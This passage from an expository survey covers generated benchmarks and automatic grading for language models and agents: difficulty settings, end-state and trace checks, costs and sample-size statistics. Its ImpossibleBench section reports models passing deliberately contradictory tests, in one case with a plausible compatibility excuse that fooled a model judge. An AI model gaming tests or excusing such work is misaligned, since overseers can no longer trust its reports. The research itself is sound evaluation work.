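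Discarding invalid draws also leaves in some that are valid but too easy to be useful. In the meeting-slot family, a calendar in which everyone is free all day has a valid answer but tests almost nothing. VeRA automatically rejects degenerate values, but its auditors still found some ranges that passed the check and made the intended problem trivial.

### Setting the difficulty

The simplest way to make generated items harder is to make them bigger. Stojanovski and colleagues compared easy and hard settings for their task families and found that scores dropped steeply. On the hard settings, o3-mini, a strong reasoning model in early 2025, scored 72 percentage points lower on code tasks and 34 lower on graph problems. It is less clear what these drops measure. One family asks for the numbers in a square grid in spiral order, with sides of 2 to 10 in the easy setting and 25 to 50 in the hard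 one. The largest grid requires a list of 2,500 numbers. The method is the same at every size, so a lower score may reflect a copying slip in a long list more than a failure to understand the task.

A programmer's guess about what makes an item hard needs testing, because some published "hard" settings do not make the task harder. For splitting strings into palindromes, the easy and hard settings are identical. For simple integration, the easy setting allows two to five terms and the hard one only three or four. In graph colouring, the hard setting allows larger graphs but also a fourth colour, which makes any given graph easier to colour. The mismatch is largest in the family that counts the 1s in a binary number, where the easy range runs up to about 2.1 billion and the hard range stops at 100 million. If the generator draws evenly from each range, 95% of the easy numbers are larger than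 any of the hard ones.

DRBencher combines a filter with a count, which adds the number of entities an agent must identify to the number of properties it must look up. Average accuracy across six models fell from 18.8% on questions with a count of 2 to 7.4% on those with a count of 4 or more. But among questions with a count of 2, models averaged 37.5% in history and 6.0% in finance, so the subject mattered more than the count. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because financial filings are rarer in training data.

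The filter discards any question that the generating model answers correctly in at least half of ten attempts, first from memory and then with tools. The difficulty of the remaining questions therefore depends on the model used. When Lee and colleagues repeated the filtering with a weaker model, 193 questions survived instead of 113. The filter may also keep bad questions, because a model will fail a question with a wrong stored answer just as it fails a hard one. VeRA's hardest items, which a judge model picks from up to five candidates per problem, failed the first human audit more often than unselected ones. They remained harder after auditors removed or repaired the faulty items, so flaws explain only part of the difference in difficulty.

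Changing the computation to make problems harder can also make them easier. Cheng and colleagues used VeRA-H on four sets of problems and found that the new accuracy was roughly 30 + 0.47 × the old accuracy, in percentage points. The two are equal at about 57%, so sets on which models scored well above that became harder, and sets on which they scored well below it became easier. On AMO-Bench, a collection of olympiad problems chosen to defeat strong models, average accuracy rose from 31.8% to 44.6% after hardening. The researchers offer three likely reasons. The original problems were unusually hard, so replacements tend to be more ordinary. A program has to compute each answer, which favours problems that a solver can work through case by case, whereas an olympiad problem may need a clever insight. The judge also approves only items whose answers it can tell from wrong ones, which excludes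 many of the hardest.

SynthCorp sets difficulty by adding complications, such as outdated copies of tables or rules that appear only in a memo. For questions that combine several complications, the system removes each one from the answer program in turn and confirms that the result changes. This shows that ignoring a complication leads to a wrong answer, but not that solvers will find it hard to spot. In a simulated retailer with 100 operational tables, Zhang and colleagues classed 25 of the 31 questions as requiring a document. Given only the question and the database structure, Opus 5.5 answered about 24 of the 31 questions (77%) correctly. Even if it got all six of the other questions right, it must have answered about 18 of the 25 correctly without reading any documents. Perhaps the table and column names revealed the rules.

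## How can a program check what an agent did?

The items described so far end in a reply, which code can compare with a stored answer or test directly. Agents also take actions, such as canceling orders and editing files, and an agent that reports "I've booked the meeting" may not have booked it. To grade these actions, a program has to examine either the final state of the system or a record of the agent's steps.

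### Checking the end state

Suppose an agent can read and edit an office calendar, and its task is to book an hour for Ann, Ben and Cem at the earliest time that suits all three. Given the same free periods as before, the answer program returns 15:00. Once the agent stops, an end-state check searches the calendar database for an event that lists all three people and runs from 15:00 to 16:00. The agent passes if such an event exists.

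The program checks only the result, so agents can take different routes and still pass. One agent might search for each person by name while another pages through the day, and both pass if they end with the same event in the database. TravelPlanner also checks only the result, testing a written plan against a list of constraints.

*AgentMercury* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) uses end-state checks on a large scale. Jeong and Yoon generated 4,783 simulated companies, each with several connected services, such as customer records, email and the chat program Slack. They wrote a generator that produced 43,300 tasks set in 4,326 of these companies. Each task has between 2 and 10 conditions on the final database, with an average of 5.4. Every condition takes one of three forms: a record exists, a field has a given value, or a field does not have a given value. Conditions this simple are easy to audit,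 but they don't cover any record the designer did not think to mention.

Some conditions span several services. For example, a company might require an invoice in the billing system for every sale in the customer database. The agent may have to find this rule in the company's internal documents, and after the run, code checks whether the agent complied. The simulator does not create the invoice automatically or stop an agent that forgets it. If it did, every agent would comply, and the item would not test whether agents follow the rule on their own.

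Jeong and Yoon built AgentMercury to train models rather than rank them. Its database conditions are deterministic, but its reward settings also include a model judge and penalties for faults such as repetition, so the reward as a whole is not deterministic.

### Replaying a run

In AgentMercury, the same action in the same state always has the same result. A seed fixes the starting state *s*₀. If *a*ₜ is the agent's action at step *t*, the next state is

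*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *T* is the simulator's own code. Applying *T* to each recorded action in turn rebuilds the final state exactly, so a tester only has to keep the seed and the list of actions.

This lets a designer fix grading mistakes without running the model again. Suppose a typo made the calendar check search for an event that ended at 17:00. The designer could correct the check, rebuild the end state of every old run and grade the runs again.

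Replay shows only what the agent did in one run, so measuring its reliability still takes repeated runs. Old recordings are also much less useful if the designer corrects the simulated company instead of the check. For example, if Ben's calendar was wrong and the corrected one shows him busy at 15:00, an old run that booked 15:00 is weak evidence of what the agent would do now.

### Taking the model judge out of WebArena

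WebArena, a widely used benchmark for agents that operate websites, runs its 812 tasks on self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab, to help make grading deterministic. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that uses the same scoring, describes how it works. For written answers, the grader may require an exact match, accept any reply that contains the correct answer, or ask a language model whether the reply means the same thing as the correct answer. For actions, code compares the final web address, or particular elements of the page, with the expected values.

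These methods can fail. Under the "contains" rule, a reply that listed every product in the shop would be marked correct on a question about the best-selling one. A model judge may give different verdicts on the same reply, and a check that reads a page element stops working when someone redesigns the page.

*WebArena-Verified*, a revised release from the software company ServiceNow, drops substring matching and the model judge. Agents must return a structured reply with separate fields for the type of work, the outcome and any data they found. In one task, the agent must find the monthly number of successful orders from January to May 2023. In the sample reply, the agent writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March". Code converts the months to full lower-case names and the counts to a standard number format, then compares the result with the stored answer.

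On some tasks that asked for information, the original grader only tested whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent that opened the page and stopped there would pass. In the new version, that agent fails because it has to declare in a structured reply that it retrieved data and supply the data.

ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* documentation gives an example of a question that was hard to grade because it left the answer format open. The question asks for the full address of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. One agent on the public leaderboard replied with a long sentence about Buffalo-Niagara airport that included the street, town and county. The new version asks for each airport's name, state and postal code. The sample answer contains two airports, so the agent had also missed one, which is easier to see once the format is fixed. But the revised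 question no longer tests whether the agent can find a full address.

For actions, ServiceNow replaced the page-element checks with a log of the browser's network traffic. When an agent submits a form, the browser sends a request to the server, and the log records the address, the data and the server's status code. Code compares these with the expected values. Testers can grade a saved log at any time without running the websites, so it serves much the same purpose as replay. However, the log shows only that the agent sent a request and the server reported success, not what the database contains. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the method also cannot confirm what text appeared on the page or how the page looked.

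The changes took a lot of human work because people reviewed every task, reference answer and check. *WebArena Verified*, the paper that introduced the new version, reports that it produced about 11% fewer false negatives (correct runs that the grader marks as failures) on the one baseline agent tested. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web-agent benchmark, reports that its deterministic checks agreed with a model judge 99.87% of the time. The researchers also used the judge to validate the checks, so this figure measures agreement more than accuracy. TimeWarp still uses the judge for two subjective goals, for which no one had written a rule that code could apply.

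### What an end-state check misses

The calendar check can pass a failed attempt or reject a successful one. It tests only whether the calendar has an event that lists Ann, Ben and Cem from 15:00 to 16:00.

| What the agent does | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|
| Books the three people from 15:00 to 16:00 | Pass | Yes |
| Makes the same booking and deletes Ben's client call the next morning | Pass | No, it caused harm |
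| Makes the same booking after opening Cem's private medical notes | Pass | No, if the notes were off limits |
| Puts a separate one-hour entry at 15:00 in each person's calendar | Fail | No, all three have the hour booked |

The designer could catch the deleted call by comparing the whole database before and after the run and allowing only the expected change. But this check would also fail an agent that helpfully attached an agenda. A stricter comparison catches more harm but rejects more good work, so someone has to decide which extra changes are acceptable. When the correct outcome is to change nothing, a full comparison will pass an agent that does nothing, as happened on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench.

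Checks on network traffic have similar gaps. By default, ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* tests only the most recent request that matches the expected address. If an agent cancelled the wrong order and then the right one, the check for the right order would pass, and the designer would need another check to catch the mistake. One of ServiceNow's own examples is instead too strict. The task is to open a particular product page, but the check also requires the agent to have arrived from the search page, so an agent that followed a link from the home page would fail.

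XLANG, the research group behind OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, found several valid solutions that its checks did not cover. One task was to join two data files, but the instruction did not mention the header rows, so the check had to accept several correct results. Another was to change the background of a code editor. The designers had marked this as impossible, but models did it by installing an extension.

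Comparing databases cannot show that the agent opened Cem's medical notes, because reading a record does not change it. To detect this, a program needs a log of what the agent opened.

### Checking the evidence behind an answer

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores agents partly on such a log. Its test questions concern a simulated company with 72 people, nine systems and 22,530 events over 60 days. The systems include Slack, the ticket tracker Jira and the internal wiki Confluence. Each person's role determines which systems they can open, and the documents are dated.

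Some questions ask whether a person could have known something by a certain date. Suppose a report of 12 March names a customer as likely to leave, and the question is whether an employee could have known this on 5 March. An agent that answers yes based on the report has relied on a document that did not yet exist. Other questions ask whether something failed to happen, such as whether nobody wrote a report after an incident. An agent should conclude that there is no report only after searching the places where it would be. The remaining questions ask whether one event caused another.

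Code gives each run an answer score and a trajectory score, which measures whether the agent searched where it should have and used valid evidence. The combined score is

*S* = (*w*ₐ · answer + *w*ₜ · trajectory) · (1 − *v*)²

where *v* is the share of the agent's tool calls that broke an access or date rule. For questions about things that did not happen, the weights are *w*ₐ = 0.3 and *w*ₜ = 0.7, because a lucky "no" is easy to produce. An agent that broke a rule in half its calls would keep only a quarter of its score.

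In Flynt's main example, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to determine whether anyone had created a Confluence page involving an employee called Jamie on 2 March. The page existed, but the agent replied that it did not and cited a different page in a fluent explanation. Two model judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, read the question and the reply and scored the reply 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval gave it an answer score of 0.000. According to the log, the agent had never opened the correct page. Its trajectory score was 0.273, for a combined score of 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191.

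This comparison is less favourable to trace checks than it looks. The judges had neither the log nor the correct answer, so they could only assess whether the reply sounded plausible. The reply was also wrong, so an ordinary answer key would have caught it, although the log helps a developer by showing the reason for the error. Flynt's larger claim is that agents can reach correct answers through evidence they should not have used, which an answer key would miss. None of the three worked examples shows this, because the agent's answer was wrong in all of them.

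The results across all 96 questions also raise doubts about the questions themselves. Flynt ran the same model without access to the company's records. On questions about causes, its answer score was 0.220 without the records and 0.063 with them. On questions about things that did not happen, the scores were 0.487 and 0.359. Flynt notes that a small gap between the two settings may mean that a model can guess answers from the phrasing. The model scored lower with the records on these two of the three question types, and with only one model tested it is hard to say why.

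A trace check also depends on how its author defines the rules. In another example, the question was whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The correct answer was no, because her role gave her no access to meeting transcripts. The agent opened four transcripts, saw that Patty had attended a different meeting with both colleagues, and answered yes. The log recorded seven access violations. The agent's reasoning was weak, but the rule is also narrow. It treats "could have known" as "had permission to open the record", although in a real office one of the colleagues might have told Patty about the discussion.

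The arithmetic in this example also seems to leave out the penalty. The weights for this type of question are 0.4 and 0.6, and the trajectory score was 0.384, so a run with no violations would score 0.230. Flynt reports the same score for the run with seven violations. A deterministic score is repeatable, but someone still has to check that the code applies the formula.

GroundEval saves some of the work of writing the rules by drafting them from an agent's run, and a person then corrects the draft. The draft contains no rules about systems the agent didn't use in that run, so the reviewer has to notice the gap. Evidence that a developer put in the agent's prompt beforehand does not appear in the log.

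### Checking whether an agent declines to answer

Sometimes an agent should conclude that the data cannot answer the question. This is hard to test with real research data, because experts may disagree about whether an answer exists. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) avoids the problem by generating the data too.

The simulator uses a seed to produce a folder of files that resembles a research project. A small language model generates the project, the folder names and the formulas that relate the variables, and code then fills the tables with random values. The simulator can regenerate a project from its seed because the model runs locally with fixed software versions, unlike the systems described earlier that call outside models. An exact copy may still require the same hardware.

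A second program writes the questions, using complete information about how the data were produced. For example, one question about a project on ethanol-producing yeast strains asks for the median amount of leftover glucose, counting only files from a certain run, date and acidity range, and only rows with a certain temperature and a certain range of yeast concentration. The program applies the same filters and computes the median. The question has no answer if no rows match the filters, or if the variable is a category, such as a strain name, which has no median. Every prompt tells the model to reply "not possible" in such cases, so code can grade that reply as exactly as it grades a number.

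The test set had 500 questions, 139 of which had no answer, so a program that always replied "not possible" would score 27.8%. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 49.2% of all answers correct, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 43.7%. Three open-weight models scored between 24.2% and 29.7%, and two of them scored below that program.

Bentham and Srikumar therefore also report precision, the share of "not possible" replies that were right, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. The program that always declined would have perfect recall but a precision of 27.8%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 80% and 83% on both measures, so each answered 17% to 20% of the unanswerable questions. The open models were usually right when they declined but missed many unanswerable questions.

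The grade does not distinguish a model that declined because it worked out that no rows matched from one that gave up because it could not find the files. Bentham and Srikumar read 100 wrong answers from each model and recorded the first error in each. They found that weaker models often failed while finding files or interpreting the columns, before they reached the point of deciding whether to decline. They also acknowledge that their notion of an unanswerable question is narrower than the uncertainty scientists face. It covers clear reasons to decline, such as an empty table, but not matters of judgement, such as whether an experiment was badly designed.

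The exactness also depends on how the question is worded. Generated questions are stilted, so Bentham and Srikumar had language models rephrase them. In a hand check of 50 questions, the best rephraser kept the original meaning in 96% of cases, but Gemma 3 27B did so in only 62%. One original question specified a chi-square test, but Gemma reduced it to whether the relationship was statistically significant, so a solver could reasonably choose another test and reach a different conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 43.7% on the original wording to 27.8% on Gemma's versions, and some of that drop must be due to faulty questions.

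### Tests that contradict the task

Rules are hardest to check when an agent has a reason to break them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such a reason by making coding tasks impossible to pass honestly. It takes problems from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and alters the tests so that they contradict the task description.

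In one problem, the agent must write a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by *k* and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with *k* = 3, the correct count is two (12 and 18). The expected value in the altered test is three, so a correct function fails it. In a second version of each task, the tests contain both the correct value and a wrong one for the same input, and no ordinary function can satisfy both. Under the instructions, the agent must not edit the tests, and it must stop and explain if a test contradicts the description. Any pass therefore counts as a violation, and the ideal score is 0%.

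A language model altered the tests, and some of its changes failed to create a conflict. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered set of tests on the original correct solution and on the unrepaired code, and discarded the set if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks whose tests had a single wrong value and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, and 349 tasks remained in each version. They did not check the 103 contest problems this way because those problems have no standard solutions.

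Among leading models of 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of the tasks with contradictory tests, and GPT-4.1 passed few. Stronger models generally had higher pass rates, but newer Claude models had lower rates than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rates were much lower on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with a single wrong value.

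The rates depend heavily on the instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, both GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the time under two looser sets of instructions. Under the strictest set, GPT-5 passed 1% of the time and o3 33%. The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the description and also to pass all the tests, which no correct program could do. A pass there shows which instruction the model prioritized, so the researchers' term, "cheating", seems too strong. The term is easier to defend under the strictest instructions.

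Letting agents stop and ask for human help also reduced rule-breaking. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% with this option and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. A single figure for a model's tendency to break rules would therefore be misleading without a description of the set-up.

Passing an altered test shows that the agent's work contradicts the description, but not that the agent meant to cheat. In one task, the description said that database code should stop using outdated names for two settings. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and explained that it was preserving compatibility with older programs. Zhong and colleagues say that such explanations may be excuses or honest misunderstandings,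 and that the records do not show which.

A model judge accepted this explanation as legitimate. Every pass is a violation by design, so the researchers could measure how often judges missed one. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the violations on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve more files and leave more room for plausible excuses.

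The pass rate also misses some violations. An agent that tries and fails to get around an altered test gets the same score as one that stops and reports the problem. On the unaltered benchmarks, where the tests agree with the description, a pass doesn't show whether the agent followed the instructions, because the tests check only how the finished code behaves. When the judges flagged some of these passing runs, Zhong and colleagues read a selection by hand and found that most had broken the instructions.

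## How much does it save, and how much more can be measured?

Labeling a benchmark by hand takes about as much work for the thousandth item as for the first. With a generator, nearly all the work goes into designing the item family, and each further item takes a moment of computing time. Either way, testers still have to pay to run models on the items.

### A cost model

Suppose a benchmark has *F* families of *m* items each, and testers run *M* models *K* times on every item. The total cost is roughly

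*C* = *Fa* + *Fmb* + *FmMK*(*r* + *g*)

Here *a* is the cost of building one family, *b* the cost of producing one item from it, *r* the cost of one attempt by a model, and *g* the cost of grading that attempt. In a hand-written test, every item is its own family, so *m* = 1. An annotation-free design brings *b* and *g* close to zero but does not change *r*. If a language model writes the programs, *a* can be small too.

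Cheng and colleagues spent about $100 using VeRA to turn 1,319 grade-school problems into families, or under 8 cents each. Competition problems cost about $11 each, or $660 for the 60 from two years of AIME. Neither figure includes the audit, in which six PhD-level experts solved items and compared their answers with the program's. For families that keep the original computation, Cheng and colleagues think people can skip checking later draws once a sample has passed. They still want an expert to audit hardened items before use, so for those *b* is well above zero.

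### What expert-built tasks cost

Agent benchmarks can still take a lot of labour to build, even when grading is automatic. *OSWorld* (2024) reports that nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours over more than three months on 369 desktop tasks, or 4.9 hours per task. Tasks in a single application took 2.4 hours on average, and tasks that span several took 7.4. Double-checking took another 400 hours. Writing and testing the checker took about two hours per task, and the students could reuse little because the tasks needed 134 different checking functions.

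*TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a software firm in which agents do office work and message simulated colleagues. Twenty people spent more than two months and about 3,000 hours producing its 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task. They had to create company data and write separate checks for the intermediate steps of each task.

The most expensive of these designs also needs people to grade the answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks based on real work in 44 occupations. A task takes an expert 8.6 hours on average, worth $391 at median wages, so the whole set represents roughly $517,000 of work. Reviewers checked each task about five times. To test a model on a subset of 220 tasks, OpenAI collected three attempts per task and had three experts compare each one with a professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, at over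 an hour each. Experts sometimes ranked several pieces of work at once, which would spread the time over several models, but *g* is still the main expense. OpenAI trained an automatic grader to reduce this expense. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute.

*AgentSynth* (2025) reports a cost of $0.60 per generated desktop task. One model carries out a chain of simple subtasks, and another merges them into a single instruction. Building a task by hand would cost $8.80 to $110 for OSWorld and $34 to $425 for TheAgentCompany, assuming wages of $2 to $25 an hour. Some of this saving comes from accepting more errors. A model judge grades the generated tasks, and its verdicts matched those of people only 88% of the time. People also judged 9% of a sample of the tasks to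 be unrealistic or infeasible.

### Running the models can cost more

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine existing agent benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At $25 an hour, the students' work on OSWorld would be worth $45,000, so this round of testing cost nearly as much as writing a whole benchmark. Evaluating one agent cost an average of $13 on a set of scientific data tasks and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 website tasks, with the other benchmarks in between. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

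For generated tasks, running costs quickly exceed the cost of creating the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on TheAgentCompany, cost $4.20 per attempt, seven times the cost of generating an AgentSynth task. At that price, it would take about 100 attempts, such as ten models running ten times each, to match the $425 cost of writing a task by hand.

Running models on even short maths questions can cost more than writing the questions. Cheng and colleagues had 16 models answer 2,638 new grade-school questions five times each, for a total of 211,040 answers. The $100 spent on creating the questions comes to about 0.05 cents per answer. At the price of GPT-5, one of the models tested, that buys 47 tokens, or roughly 35 words, which is shorter than most worked solutions.

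The cost of an attempt also depends on the scaffold, the code that gives a model its tools and instructions. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to run GPT-5 with one scaffold and $1,577 to run Claude Sonnet 4 with another, and the two scored within two percentage points of each other. Allowing models more reasoning did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The team also had to discard results it had already paid for, after finding that one scaffold's worked examples included real test items.

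Repeating runs multiplies the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight runs of everything would have raised the $40,000 to about $320,000. The same article reports that researchers can often drop most items from question-and-answer benchmarks and still rank models in nearly the same order, which saves money but weakens the case for large tests. One project cut a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction was only 2 to 3.5 times. Extra items would therefore help on agent benchmarks, where they are expensive to run, but may not be needed on question-and-answer benchmarks, where they are cheapest.

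### Why 5,000 items can count as 196

If a model gets a fraction *p* of *n* independent items right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 5,000 items and 50% accuracy, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. But items from one family are not independent. A model that wrongly treats Ben as unavailable for a meeting that ends exactly when his free period does will make the same mistake on many calendars.

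The usual measure of this dependence is the intra-cluster correlation *ρ*, which *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Here, the groups are families. If *ρ* = 0, knowing how a model did on one item says nothing more about the rest of the family. If *ρ* = 1, the model gets every item in a family right or every item wrong, and one item would have been enough. The effective sample size is

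*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The divisor is called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It matters in any field with grouped data. For instance, 200 heart cells, 20 from each of 10 rats, count as about 19 independent cells when *ρ* = 0.5, according to *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*.

With 100 families of 50 items each and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 5,000 items count as 5,000/25.5, or about 196, independent items. At 50% accuracy the margin of error is 7 points, five times what it would be if all 5,000 items were independent.

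Drawing more items barely helps. As *m* grows, *n*ₑ approaches *F*/*ρ*, which is 200 here.

| Items per family | Total items | Effective sample | 95% margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 9.8 points |
| 2 | 200 | 133 | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 7.3 points |
| 50 | 5,000 | 196 | 7.0 points |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 199.8 | 6.9 points |

Adding new families helps. Reaching a margin of 1.4 points takes 3,750 families (7,500 items) with two items per family, or 2,550 families (127,500 items) with 50 per family.

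The *ρ* of 0.5 is an assumption, but at least one real test comes close to it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared naive margins of error with margins corrected for grouping. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected margin was 3.05 times the naive one. That implies an effective sample of about 1,030 and, if the groups were of equal size, a *ρ* of about 0.54. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.28. MGSM is closer to a generated family, since each group is one problem in different wordings. The correction tends to understate the error when there are too few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum.

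The 7-point margin applies when testers treat the 100 families as a sample of a wider skill, such as grade-school maths in general. If they only want to know how a model does on these 100 families, only the variation within families adds error, and the margin on 5,000 items falls to about 1 point. A report that uses the narrower margin for a claim about the wider skill overstates its precision.

How items are counted also affects audits. Cheng and colleagues' auditors found no errors in 209 new competition items, which puts the error rate below 1.4% with 95% confidence if every item is independent. But the items came from only 149 families, and items in the same family share an answer program. Counting each family once raises the bound to 2.0%.

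Grouping does the most damage when testers are looking for rare failures, even though these seem to require huge generated tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no harmful replies should change a tester's mind. If the question is whether a model gives harmful replies 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean result on 458 prompts shifts the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same shift requires about 4,600 prompts under Kaur's formula. A generator could produce 5,000 prompts from 100 templates within seconds, but the formula assumes nearly independent prompts, and these would be far from independent.

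### How many items to draw from each family

Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between building more families and drawing more items from each. Let *c* be the cost of running and grading one item across all the planned models and attempts. The margin is smallest when

*m* = √((*a*/*c*) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, the best number of items per family is √(*a*/*c*). Suppose a competition family costs $11 to build and an answer costs 10 cents. For a tester with one model and one attempt per item, the best number is about 10. With 16 models and five attempts each, *c* rises to $8 and the best number falls to about one. Cheng and colleagues used two per AIME problem, which is close. For agent tasks that cost $0.60 to generate and $4.20 to attempt, the formula gives less than one, so the money is better spent on new families.

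Repeating the same item has a similar limit. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question four times halves the variance of the average score, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Four times as many independent questions would cut it by three-quarters with the same number of runs. Repeats are still needed to measure consistency. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a τ-bench result in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs.

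### What cheap items are good for

Generated items let researchers plot accuracy against difficulty. *AgentSynth* sets difficulty by the number of subtasks it merges. GPT-5.1 completed 62% of tasks at level 1, then 32%, 20%, 22%, 16%, and 14% at level 6. The overall decline is clear, but each level had only 50 tasks, so a score near 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the differences between the middle levels are mostly noise. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 680 independent tasks per level, or 4,100 in total. Generating them would cost about $2,500, and running each model on them would cost about $17,000 at TheAgentCompany's $4.20 per attempt.

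As with the spiral grids, the decline may come more from length than from harder reasoning. Templates can also raise difficulty while keeping each problem's logic fixed, as *LPDS* (2026) does.

Fresh draws also show how much a score depends on incidental details. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 grade-school math problems into templates and drew from each one 50 times, producing 50 versions of a 100-question test that differ only in details such as names and numbers. It recommends treating a model's performance as the distribution of its scores across versions instead of a single number. If the scores vary widely, a gap of a few points between two models on one fixed version may be due to the numbers chosen. Running this check on a hand-written test would require someone to write the other versions.

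The largest gain comes from controlled comparisons, in which researchers change one factor and keep everything else the same. Any two models that answer the same items already benefit, because an item that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them item by item halves the variance of the difference between them. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.)

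With a generator, researchers can apply the same idea to the questions. They could give a model the same calendars as a list of times and as an email thread, and any systematic difference in its scores would come from the format. Suppose they did this for all 100 families, with 50 items per family in each format. If the format has the same effect in every family, the differences in difficulty between families cancel out, leaving only the variation within families. At 50% accuracy, the margin on the difference between formats is then about 1.4 points, compared with 7 points on either score alone. If the effect varies between families, the number of families again limits how precisely researchers can estimate its average.

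## How often are the computed answers and checks wrong?

A deterministic grader can be consistently wrong. Suppose the programmer who wrote the answer program for the meeting-slot family typed < where the rule needs ≤, so that a meeting cannot end exactly when someone's free period does. The program would reject 15:00 to 16:00, because Ben is free only until 16:00, and would return a later slot or none. It would make the same mistake on every calendar where the right slot runs to the end of a free period. Rerunning the grader would not reveal the error, because it would give the same verdict each time. Drawing more items would not help either, because the error affects the same share of the family regardless of sample size.

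The question and the checker can also be at fault.

| Fault | Example from the meeting-slot family | What happens to scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer program | The code treats a meeting that ends at 16:00 as a clash for Ben | Correct replies fail |
| Ambiguous wording | The question does not say that Cem's times are in another time zone | Replies based on a fair reading fail |
| Impossible item | The three people have no common hour, but the question asks for one | Every reply fails |
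| Check too strict | The code accepts "15:00" but not "3 pm" | Correct replies fail |
| Check too loose | The code searches the reply for "15:00", so a list of every hour passes | Wrong replies pass |
| Trivial shortcut | In many items the right action is to book nothing | An agent that does nothing passes |

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked ten widely used agent benchmarks against a list of good practices. Seven had flaws in the tasks, such as shortcuts or impossible items, and seven had flaws in the grading.

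### Puzzles that nobody could solve

The most publicized case of an impossible item came from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be enlarged one step at a time. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked that every move was legal and that the final position was the goal. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, and the paper suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

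The original version of Apple's paper included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution and counted every reply to them as a failure. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people for larger ones. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat of three is enough for up to five pairs but not for six or more, while a boat of four works for any number. Lawsen (2025) pointed out the error within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*.

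The simulator's verdicts were correct, since any list of crossings for six pairs breaks a rule. The weakness of checkers that work without a stored answer is that they can test any proposed solution but don't reveal when no solution exists. The designers could have found that six pairs have no solution almost instantly, with a program that searches every arrangement of the people and the boat. There are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, since each of the 12 people and the boat is on one of two banks.

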